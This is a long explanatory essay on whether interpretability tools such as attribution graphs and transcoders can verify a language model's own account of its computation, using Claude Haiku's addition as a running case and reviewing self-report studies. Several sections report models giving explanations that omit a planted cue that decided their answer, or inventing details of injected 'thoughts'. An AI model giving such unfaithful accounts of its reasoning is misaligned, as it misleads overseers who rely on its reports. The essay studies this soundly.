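The most demanding test replaces every MLP and lets the copy run by itself, so that errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer research model. To exclude easy prompts, they used only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

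The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, not Haiku. The replacement model's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and nearly twice as high for Haiku, at 21.7%, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

Other copies have done better or worse, depending on the model, the transcoder and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a small set of prompts chosen for that study. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that its cross-layer transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variation in activity in GPT-2 and a small Llama model. All of these figures are averages, so a copy with a good average could still be poor at addition.

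### Why an exact match proves little

Ameisen and colleagues build the graphs from what they call the local replacement model, a more closely fitted version of the copy that they make anew for each prompt. They record how strongly token positions attend to one another in the original model and the factors by which it rescales its activity, then hold both fixed. They also add a constant to each predicted MLP output to correct for what the transcoder missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.

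The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activity and output on its own prompt. This would be true however bad the transcoder was because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error nodes contain everything the transcoder fails to capture. If the transcoder had learned nothing, the error nodes would supply the full output of every MLP, and the replacement model would still answer 95.

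Suppose the original squares its input and the copy doubles it. For an input of 3, the original gives 9 and the copy gives 6, so a researcher adds a correction of 3 to make them agree. The difference in method shows only when we change the input. If we change it to 4 and leave the correction in place, the original gives 16 and the copy gives 11.

Ameisen and colleagues test what they call mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change inside the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects. In the 18-layer model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The similarity fell as the effects passed through more layers, and their sizes diverged even more than their directions. Larger transcoders reconstruct activity better but did slightly worse on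 direction, so better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the mechanism more faithful.

The graphs did better at the narrower task of showing which features influence which. The researchers removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. So a graph is a fairly good guide to short stretches of computation but a worse one to long chains. The addition circuit has several links, from digits to lookup-table features to features of the sum to the answer.

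Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about people. They argue that matching outputs is a behavioural standard, which two mechanisms with the same outputs meet equally well. They are right about outputs, but the tests that change the model's internals are stricter, and replacement models partly fail them.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This estimate measures how often the researchers learned something from a graph, not how often the graph was right. They also chose the cases they published, including addition, from among the successes.

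### Activity the graph leaves out

An error node affects other nodes, but nothing in the graph affects it, so a researcher who traces the computation back to an error node can't trace it any further. In one example, someone disguises a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal. Haiku may have recognised the request as harmful in activity that the transcoder missed, so someone relying on the graph might wrongly conclude that it never did.

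Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with a replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and the small Llama model. To make their graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then draw a simplified diagram of what they consider the most interesting parts, and deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour it explains.

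A carry could be lost at any of these stages. It has only two possible values, so it might take up very little of the model's activity. A transcoder could then have a low average error without reproducing it. We can't tell from an average error of 21.7% whether the missing part is unimportant detail or the step in dispute.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for declining to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't show this. Haiku could represent a carry in a similar way. It might have a feature for "the ones digits add up to less than 10" that lowers the tens digit, and 6+9 might suppress that feature. The graph for 36+59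 would then contain no carry feature, even though Haiku had made the same distinction a person makes by carrying.

### Attention that the graph doesn't explain

Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Haiku answers correctly with option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)" when B is the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three "correct answer" features that appear to matter, and they suspect that these guide attention to the right option.

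If Haiku's account were that it chose B because the war ended in 1945, the absence of that reason from the graph would not be evidence that the account was invented, because the graph could not have shown the reason.

Attention could similarly help Haiku carry. A layer might compute that 6+9 is more than 9, and this might cause a later attention layer to fetch different information about the tens. The graph would show that information arriving but not its dependence on the ones digits. The usual interventions would not show the dependence either, because Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed when they change features. This may not be very likely for such a short sum, but their experiments don't test it.

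### Memorised examples in place of a rule

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder memorises something that the original model does not. The original turns each number in a list into its absolute value, so that −3 becomes 3. It does this with

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Each number in the list has its own pair of these units, so no number affects the result for any other. The training lists are random, with each number either 0 or somewhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them learns the correct units easily.

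Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear again and again in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

extra output = p × ReLU(λ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ is a weight that the transcoder learns, not the penalty on active features in the loss. Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. For the list p, the first three numbers add up to 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct. The transcoder does this with one active feature, while the original's method needs three. The features for the individual numbers have shifted so that they are no longer active on p.

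If the second number in p falls from 1 to 0.9, the original outputs 1, 0.9 and 1. The memorising feature outputs 0.9 for all three, as long as the other features stay off. A graph for p would show each output depending on all three inputs, though in the original each depends on only one. Olah found that the transcoder learns such a feature only if an example recurs in the training data and there is a penalty for using many features.

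Sums of single digits probably meet both conditions. There are only 100 pairs of ones digits, and each must appear many times in a transcoder's training text. The transcoder could therefore have memorised the sum of 6 and 9 as a lookup-table feature, even if Haiku gets the 5 by a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues' argument that a feature cannot detect a sum directly shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that the step has to be a table.

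Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem in a review by five research organisations of attempts to replicate the method. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not its geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth arrangement into many separate cases. In their example, addition, attribution graphs show lookup tables instead of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. If Haiku's output described its addition as movement around a ten-hour clock, its graph might make this description look false even if it were true.

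This distortion matters less for the claim about carrying, since neither a clock nor a table of last digits needs a carry. It does affect the researchers' description of what Haiku does instead.

Olah suggests a possible remedy, which he calls Jacobian matching. A layer's Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the original's first three numbers at p, it is

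1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

With the memorising feature and the same illustrative values, all nine entries are 1. Olah trained the transcoder with an added penalty for differences between the two tables. Comparing full tables would take too much computation in practice, so he compared the effects of random small changes, which gives the same result on average. The memorising feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly wrong.

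Matching the Jacobian does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism. A transcoder can achieve the match by using barely active features with large weights, which keeps the sparsity penalty low. An exact match may also be undesirable in a language model. Each neuron helps to represent several things, so the true Jacobian includes many small effects that are by-products of this sharing. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks colleagues to treat it like an early result mentioned at a lab meeting.

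### Several steps collapsed into one

The most worrying distortion for Haiku's account can make sequential steps look like parallel paths. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer works out which input in each pair, if either, is true while the other is false. Its second layer uses those results to determine whether the inputs differ in both pairs.

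The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. But it had no active features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final result directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder therefore computes the intermediate results and the final answer separately, both from the inputs, whereas the real network computes the final answer from the intermediate results, and cutting that link destroys the answer.

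The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined size of a feature's writing weights, which is calculated like the length of a diagonal. A feature that writes to one layer with a strength of 1 has a combined size of 1, while a feature that writes to each of four layers with that strength has a combined size of √(1+1+1+1) = 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total size of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

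A replacement model could collapse the steps of Haiku's addition. Suppose one layer adds 6 and 9, and a later layer uses the carry to turn 8 tens into 9. A faithful transcoder would have a feature for the carry that later features take as input. One that uses fewer features might instead have early features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" that write the approximate sum straight into the later layer, and error nodes would correct any inaccuracy. Its graph would show parallel paths for the last digit and the approximate size, with no carry between them. The researchers found roughly this graph, so its parallel layout is weak evidence that Haiku doesn't add in sequence.

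Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this risk from their own work. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to its own layer. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the cross-layer graph omits an interaction that the per-layer graph shows, in which "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other.

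The 2026 paper also compares the two tools on language models and finds that they sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. For example, Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT licence, which is a standard text permitting people to reuse software. With the cross-layer transcoder, this looks like rote memory, because features for particular words connect almost directly to the answer. With per-layer transcoders, much of the prediction comes from general features, including a group for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed that group in Gemma itself, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling", and they saw a similar effect on a licence they had invented.

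If a model explained its answer by saying "the list needed another verb", the explanation would look wrong by one graph and partly right by the other. The suppression experiment favours the per-layer graph, but nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the paper describes its evidence from language models as preliminary.

### Labels that are too coarse and connections that do nothing

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active, and this can mislead them even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to follow it, but the feature responds only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Someone relying on the first label could conclude that nothing in Haiku combines the 6 with the 9, and reject a part of the account that is roughly right. The researchers corrected the label with their plots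 of all 10,000 sums, but there is no complete set of cases to plot for a refusal or a medical diagnosis.

Features can also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so several features that someone might label "say 'during'" must each represent something more specific. They deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, so a group labelled "the sum is near 92" might contain features that behave differently when the ones digits carry.

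A strong connection between two well-labelled features can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer network in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection seems to be a by-product of fitting many connections into a small space. Other connections nearly always outweigh it, and when they don't, it makes the network's predictions slightly worse. A strong connection in Haiku from the feature for 6 and 9 to a higher tens digit would look like a carry, but researchers would still have to show that it affects Haiku's answers.

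### Which intervention results come for free

The graph can be checked by intervening in the original model, but some of the effects will match the graph whether or not it is right. To change a feature, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed, and fix their outputs at those values. Only the layers after the range respond freely.

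Suppose a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of the answer. If the researchers suppress A, B will weaken almost automatically, because they calculated the arrow from A to B using the same weights that now transmit the change. The effects on C and the answer do test the graph, provided that C comes after the intervention range. In the addition graph, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 weakens when researchers suppress "ends in 6", but this may therefore be very weak evidence that the graph is right. The effects on the features for the sum, and especially on the answer, are more informative.

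Holding the MLPs fixed can also hide a real effect. When the researchers suppressed the ones-digit features, the activity of the "near 92" features stayed steady. This counts against a carry only if the "near 92" features come after the range of layers held fixed. If they lie inside that range, the method would have blocked any carry that needed an intermediate MLP, even if Haiku normally sends one. The features for 95 did weaken, so the change reached at least some features of the sum, but the "near 92" features may be in different layers. Anyone who uses this result against Haiku's account should first check which layers the researchers held fixed.

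The choice of layers and strength also matters. The researchers typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, so the published effects are at the high end of what they could have found. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they have to push it well below zero. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism. Some of the same information may be in other features or in the error nodes, which could also contain a carry.

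### Other ways to catch an artefact

Repeating the analysis with a different tool is useful if the second tool has different weaknesses. Per-layer transcoders cannot skip steps by writing into later layers, so they are a good check on collapsing. But they have the same sparsity penalty, could memorise examples just as easily, and responded to internal changes about as faithfully as cross-layer transcoders did. For addition, the studies of individual neurons and of periodic patterns are more independent because they don't use transcoders, though they cover other models. The 18-layer model's addition features are similar to Haiku's but less precise. This agreement comes from the same kind of tool, so it could reflect the same bias.

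Error nodes have no labels, but researchers can still experiment on them. They could record the error terms while the model computes 31+52 and insert them into the run for 36+59. If the answer fell from 95 to 85, the activity that the transcoder missed would contain something that works like a carry. An answer of 83 would be harder to interpret, because the error terms might also contain the last digit. A simpler first step would be to compare the reconstruction error on sums that carry and sums that don't. If the transcoder misses a carry, its errors should differ between the two groups.

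Testing a copy on new kinds of input can reveal that it works only on the text it was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original's, and would then make large errors elsewhere. For addition, researchers could try unusual wordings, longer numbers or sums in the middle of code. Large errors would show that the copy is unreliable on those inputs. Even if the errors were small, the copy might not use the original's steps, since two methods of adding can give the same answers on every input.

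Researchers can also test a tool on a mechanism they already largely understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown that certain neurons in the model work together to favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, whose predictions matched GPT-2 Small's on 59% of tokens, and compared what it found with those neurons.

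The transcoder found the general idea. Several of the most influential features favour larger numbers, and some become active just before the largest number in a list, even when the text is about prices or measurements. But the details differed from the earlier study:

- One of the strongest features favoured late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 after a starting year of 90.
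- Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11.
- One feature favoured even years after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

The narrow features make a general comparison look like a collection of special cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this probably results from how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and admits that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner picture. It also used a measure that was designed for ordinary transformers and may not suit transcoders. The test therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the mismatch comes from the transcoder. The earlier study also described the model only partially, so some of the extra features may not be artefacts.

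Goodfire's result suggests that, for Haiku, the rough outline of a graph is more reliable than its division into separate features. If a model says it compared two years, a graph full of features for particular years is not enough to show that it didn't.

### What remains of the case against the carry

The best-supported claim in the addition graph is that Haiku combines the last digits of the two numbers to get the final 5. The plots cover every two-digit sum, and replacing the lookup-table features changed the last digit of Haiku's own output in the *Polymer* example. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features across all two-digit sums and found, for example, that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the features for 6+9 and for 7+8, so the pattern isn't limited to one prompt. It is less certain whether Haiku has a memorised table or uses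 a rule that the transcoder has broken into pieces.

The evidence that Haiku does not carry is weaker. A carry could be in the error nodes, in a feature that 6+9 switches off, in the control of attention, or in a step the transcoder skipped. Haiku's answers during the interventions fit the carry model as well as the two-path model. The effect on the "near 92" features is more informative, but it depends on which layers the researchers held fixed.

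A better test would swap activity from 31+52 into 36+59 in Haiku itself, including the activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and let attention and all later layers respond. If one such swap reliably lowered the answer by exactly ten, the carry's absence from the graph would most likely be an artefact. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so only its researchers can run this test.

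## Cases where the cause is known in advance

Anyone judging Haiku's account must first find out how Haiku adds. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases where they already know something about why a model answers as it does. They train a preference into the model, plant a cue in its prompt or measure what changes its output, and then compare its explanation with what they know. They don't need a complete circuit to do this, but they can check only the kinds of claims their knowledge covers, which may not include claims about the steps the model took.

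### Preferences that researchers trained in

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had five random weights between −100 and +100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

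score = w₁ × attribute 1 + w₂ × attribute 2 + … + w₅ × attribute 5

The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

After training, each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated the weights that best explained those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match, so the training had largely worked. The models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For the untrained versions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually like. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices,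 because they gave the reports in separate conversations.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the remaining variation may be noise in the estimated weights, since 50 choices are not many for estimating five weights. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found for people is about 0.80.

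The key here is roughly at Peacocke's level 1.5. It gives the information a model used and how much each piece mattered, but not the steps. A model that multiplies and adds as in the formula could have the same estimated weights as one that compares the new options with remembered examples. The same analysis of Haiku's sums would give each number a weight of 1, because raising either number by one raises the answer by one. The report "I gave both numbers equal weight" would then be correct whether the model carries, combines two paths or counts up.

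Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences, without any access to the process of choosing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for internal evidence of such access in models trained on similar preferences. With enough training on choices alone, some models began to report their preferences accurately. Their preferences also moved to earlier layers during training, perhaps because the models' existing mechanisms for putting things into words could reach them there. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting were more similar in models that reported accurately. This suggests that the reports are grounded in the process of choosing, but the preferences are still weights, so the evidence doesn't show what steps the models follow.

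### A planted cue that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, planted a cause by adding a sentence before a multiple-choice question. The sentence said that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. Four open models each answered 2,116 questions with and without this cue. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B chose the named option about 22% of the time. The cue raised that rate by 68.3, 65.0 and 63.8 percentage points, respectively. The rise was about 30 points in Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller Llama model.

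The next prompt asked the model why it had chosen that option. In three of the four models, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert, and in Qwen3-8B, 6.4% did. These counts seem accurate, because Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that an automatic search flagged, then searched the rest more broadly and found only eight missed mentions in 8,464 explanations. However, seven of the eight had reached the 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often.

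The figure for Qwen3-8B needs care because the prompt asked about the named option even when the model had resisted the cue and chosen another. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it resisted the cue and in 3.1% of the cases where it followed it. The 3.1% figure is the relevant one for explanations of answers the model gave.

This key is the fact that a sentence in the prompt affected the answer. Running the model twice is enough to establish it, without any knowledge of the model's circuits. It doesn't show how the model got from the sentence to its answer, or whether an explanation that omits a cause is false or just incomplete. In about a fifth of cases, the model would have chosen the option the expert named anyway, so an explanation that doesn't mention the expert may not omit a decisive cause.

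### The scrambled-label control

An explanation can depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh also tested whether the model uses its internal record of the cue when generating the explanation. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B.

The test compared pairs of prompts that differed only in which wrong option the expert named. The differences in activity gave a direction for each pair of options, and these directions predicted the differences on new questions almost perfectly, explaining about 95% of the variation. Eftekharizadeh then removed the activity along the relevant direction at one token, the last before the model's answer, and measured how this changed the model's prediction of the first token of its explanation:

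effect = shift caused by the edit ÷ shift caused by changing the cue itself

The edit had an effect of 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the effect of having the expert name the other option. This is tiny, but it was reliably above zero and larger than the effect of removing a random direction typical of the model's activity.

This may not be evidence that the explanation uses the cue, because the fitting procedure might tend to find influential directions whatever labels it receives. Comparison with a random direction can't rule this out. For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question used in the fitting, then repeated the procedure. The new direction had no consistent connection to the option that the expert had named, yet removing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. A rule fixed in advance required this share to be clearly below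 50%. Subtracting the control effect from the original leaves only about 0.07% to 0.11% of the effect of actually changing the cue.

A researcher looking for a carry could use the same control. Suppose the researcher fits a direction that separates sums that carry from sums that don't, and removing it lowers the model's answer by ten. The researcher could then scramble the labels "carries" and "doesn't carry" and fit a second direction. If removing the second direction often lowered the answer by ten too, the first result would be poor evidence of a carry.

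In another test, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the pass that chose the answer into the pass that explained it. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale when the activity came from a prompt with the same cue, and by 0.189 when it came from a prompt in which the expert had named a different option. Inserting activity clearly had an effect, but the cue it came from made little difference.

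Eftekharizadeh counts a failed control as "not established", because it doesn't show that the explanation doesn't use the cue. The main test edited one direction at one token, in the layer where the cue was easiest to read, and the explanation might use the cue somewhere else. The expert's sentence was also still in the prompt, so the explanation could have drawn on it directly. Or the model might store the cue non-linearly or spread it over several tokens. The control is imperfect too, because scrambling changes which options the procedure compares.

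Passing the control wouldn't prove that the explanation uses the cue. Llama-3.2-1B passed in a version of the test that replaced the activity along the direction with its value under the other cue. But this replacement changed the model's activity about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random control did, so its larger effect may only reflect the larger change. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, and the model might have responded to that.

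### Training models to describe their own workings

Training models on the known answers might improve their explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues did this for three kinds of description in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in 2025). They kept one copy of a model fixed as the target and trained either a second copy or a different model to describe it. The "self-explanations" are therefore a trained copy's descriptions of the original.

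The table gives the main results. The first row is a similarity score out of 100, and the other two rows show the percentage of descriptions that were exactly right.

| What the explainer describes | Source of the correct answer | Trained copy of the target | Different model, trained | Target model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a feature of Llama-3.1-8B active | Labels written by a language model | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
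| How replacing some of Qwen3-8B's activity changes its answer | Making the replacement | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| How removing a hint changes Qwen3-8B's answer | Running the model without the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

In the first task, the reference answers come from interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder supplied the features, and a language model labeled them after looking at text that activated them. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored how closely the explainer's description of each feature matched its label. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and judged only about 27% to be clear mistakes by the explainer. They attributed about 43% of the zero scores to poor labels. For example, one feature's label referred to technical terms for computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the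 explainer had correctly described it as marking contrasts.

The researchers also tested how well the trained copy's descriptions and the labels predicted each feature's activity. The descriptions did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.451 against 0.433 for the labels. A model can therefore be marked down when its description is more accurate than the label. Even a perfect label describes a feature that the autoencoder found, which may not be a natural unit of the model's computation.

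The second key also relies on an interpretability method, but it records what happened in the target model and doesn't depend on labels. For example, the researchers might insert activity from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" at a particular token and block of layers. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. An explainer trained on these interchange interventions could be asked what would happen if 1+2 replaced 6+9 inside 36+59, but it could predict the result without knowing why it happens. Much of the skill also doesn't depend on seeing the inserted activity, since an explainer trained without that activity was still right 59.9% of the time.

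The third key, like Eftekharizadeh's, records how the answer changes when a hint is present. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had worded the hint so that this happened about half the time. Training greatly improved these predictions. But a model could make them by working out what it would answer without the hint, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model has access to its earlier computation.

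The trained copy outperformed the different model in all three tasks, and in the last two it also did so when Llama-3.1-8B was the target. But the advantage isn't limited to copies of the target. Llama-3-8B, an earlier and very similar model, scored 77.0 on Llama-3.1-8B's features, not significantly different from the copy's 76.2. On Gemma-2-9B's features, a version of that model trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while a copy of the target scored 43.5. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better when their internal activity was more like the target's, so this similarity may explain much of the apparent self-knowledge.

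### Concepts injected into a model's activity

The study in which Claude disowned the word "bread" also tested self-report more directly. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity, then asked whether they noticed one. Each "thought" was a pattern of activity for a word, which he found by recording the model's activity after a request to talk about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words.

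At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The models detected an injection before they had written anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers, so the injections didn't simply make the models more likely to say yes.

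The wording of the prompt strongly affects how often models report an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it was aware of the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which repeats the experiment with an open Qwen model, reports detection rates from 0.3% to 39.9% depending on the prompt. The 20% is therefore specific to one set-up and doesn't show how well Claude can report its internal states in general.

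The researcher in these experiments knows which concept was injected, so he can confirm a report like "I notice a thought about bread" but not the details that a model adds. Opus 4.1 described one injected pattern as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that the model may have made this up. When he injected random patterns, the model sometimes still named a concept, but nobody could check its answer because the patterns had no known meaning.

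A model that correctly reports an injected thought may have noticed only that something was unusual and guessed that someone had changed its activity. In Lindsey's trials, an injected thought was always an unusual state, so a model could pass by noticing that alone. Singh and colleagues tested models on a different unusual state by telling them in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without injecting it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

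Naming the concept is another separate ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which open models detected that something was wrong but often made up an answer about which concept it was. A report can be partly right and partly wrong, as with Haiku's account of the sum.

### How far each answer key reaches

Each of these keys could support a verdict on some claim about 36+59. The table gives an illustrative claim for each.

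| Study | What the key records | Comparable claim about 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | How much each attribute affected the choices | "Both numbers counted equally" |
| Eftekharizadeh | Whether a sentence in the prompt affected the answer | "The note above the sum affected my answer" |
| Li and colleagues, features | What text makes a feature active | "This feature is active for numbers ending in 6" |
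| Li and colleagues, replaced activity | The answer after a change at one place in the network | "With activity from 31+52 here, I would answer 83" |
| Lindsey | Which concept the researcher injected | "I notice a thought about carrying" |

A researcher could check any of these claims without tracing a full circuit, but none of them is equivalent to "I carried the 1". The claim about replaced activity comes closest, because researchers could use many results of that kind to test the carry model. Testing the effect of a hint is simpler but shows less. Suppose a note in the prompt stated that the answer was 85, and Haiku answered 85 and said it had added the columns. Running the sum again without the note could show that the note had affected the answer, but not whether Haiku had also added the columns, or how.

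The steps themselves are much harder to know in advance. Training a model to give correct sums doesn't determine the method it uses. Injecting a carry requires a pattern of activity that represents one, and whether Haiku has such a pattern is in dispute. Researchers do know the steps of small networks whose weights they set by hand, but those networks can't describe what they do. Researchers could try connecting a language model to a hand-built adder that carries, then asking the model how it got its answer. If it correctly reported carrying, and described a different method when connected to an adder that used one, this would show that a model can report steps of this kind, but not whether Haiku carries.

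## Deciding which mismatches are errors

Every account of a computation differs from the computation in some way, if only because the account is shorter. Only some of these differences make the account wrong. The table sorts the differences into seven kinds. It applies once the judge has settled what the account claims and in how much detail.

| Mismatch | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The account gives less detail | Change each thing it mentions and see whether the effects it implies follow | No error if they do |
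| The model also used a route the account doesn't mention | Block the stated route and see how much support for the answer remains | Incomplete, and false only if the account claims to be the whole story |
| The account is a simplification that fails on some inputs | Repeat the test on other kinds of input | Right within a range, which it should state |
| The account has the wrong order or dependency | Change the supposed cause and see whether the supposed effect changes | False |
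| A stated step has no counterpart in the model | Search for activity that plays its part, with controls against empty matches | False, to the extent that the search was thorough |
| The account omits the cause that decided the answer | Remove that cause and run the model again | A failed explanation, even if every sentence in it is true |
| Available tests can't separate the account from a rival | Look for a test on which the two would differ | No verdict yet |

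An account can leave out much of a computation without being wrong, as a medical example shows. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and Haiku chose visual disturbances. It explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that visual disturbances were a warning sign of it. In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition activate preeclampsia features, which activate features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

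Haiku's explanation omits that features for those other disorders were also active and that pregnancy contributed far more than the pain did, but these omissions don't make it false. If Haiku had said the pain was the main clue, that would have been an error of dependency, judging by the graph.

When a model writes several words, its account can also be wrong about which step came first. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This intervention affected the line's last word only if they made it at the line break. If Haiku had said that it wrote the line first and then looked for a rhyme, it would have had the order backwards.

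The claim "I choose the rhyme before I write the line" would be right for this couplet, but it might not hold for every poem. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Haiku didn't plan words in the other poems or their transcoder missed the features.

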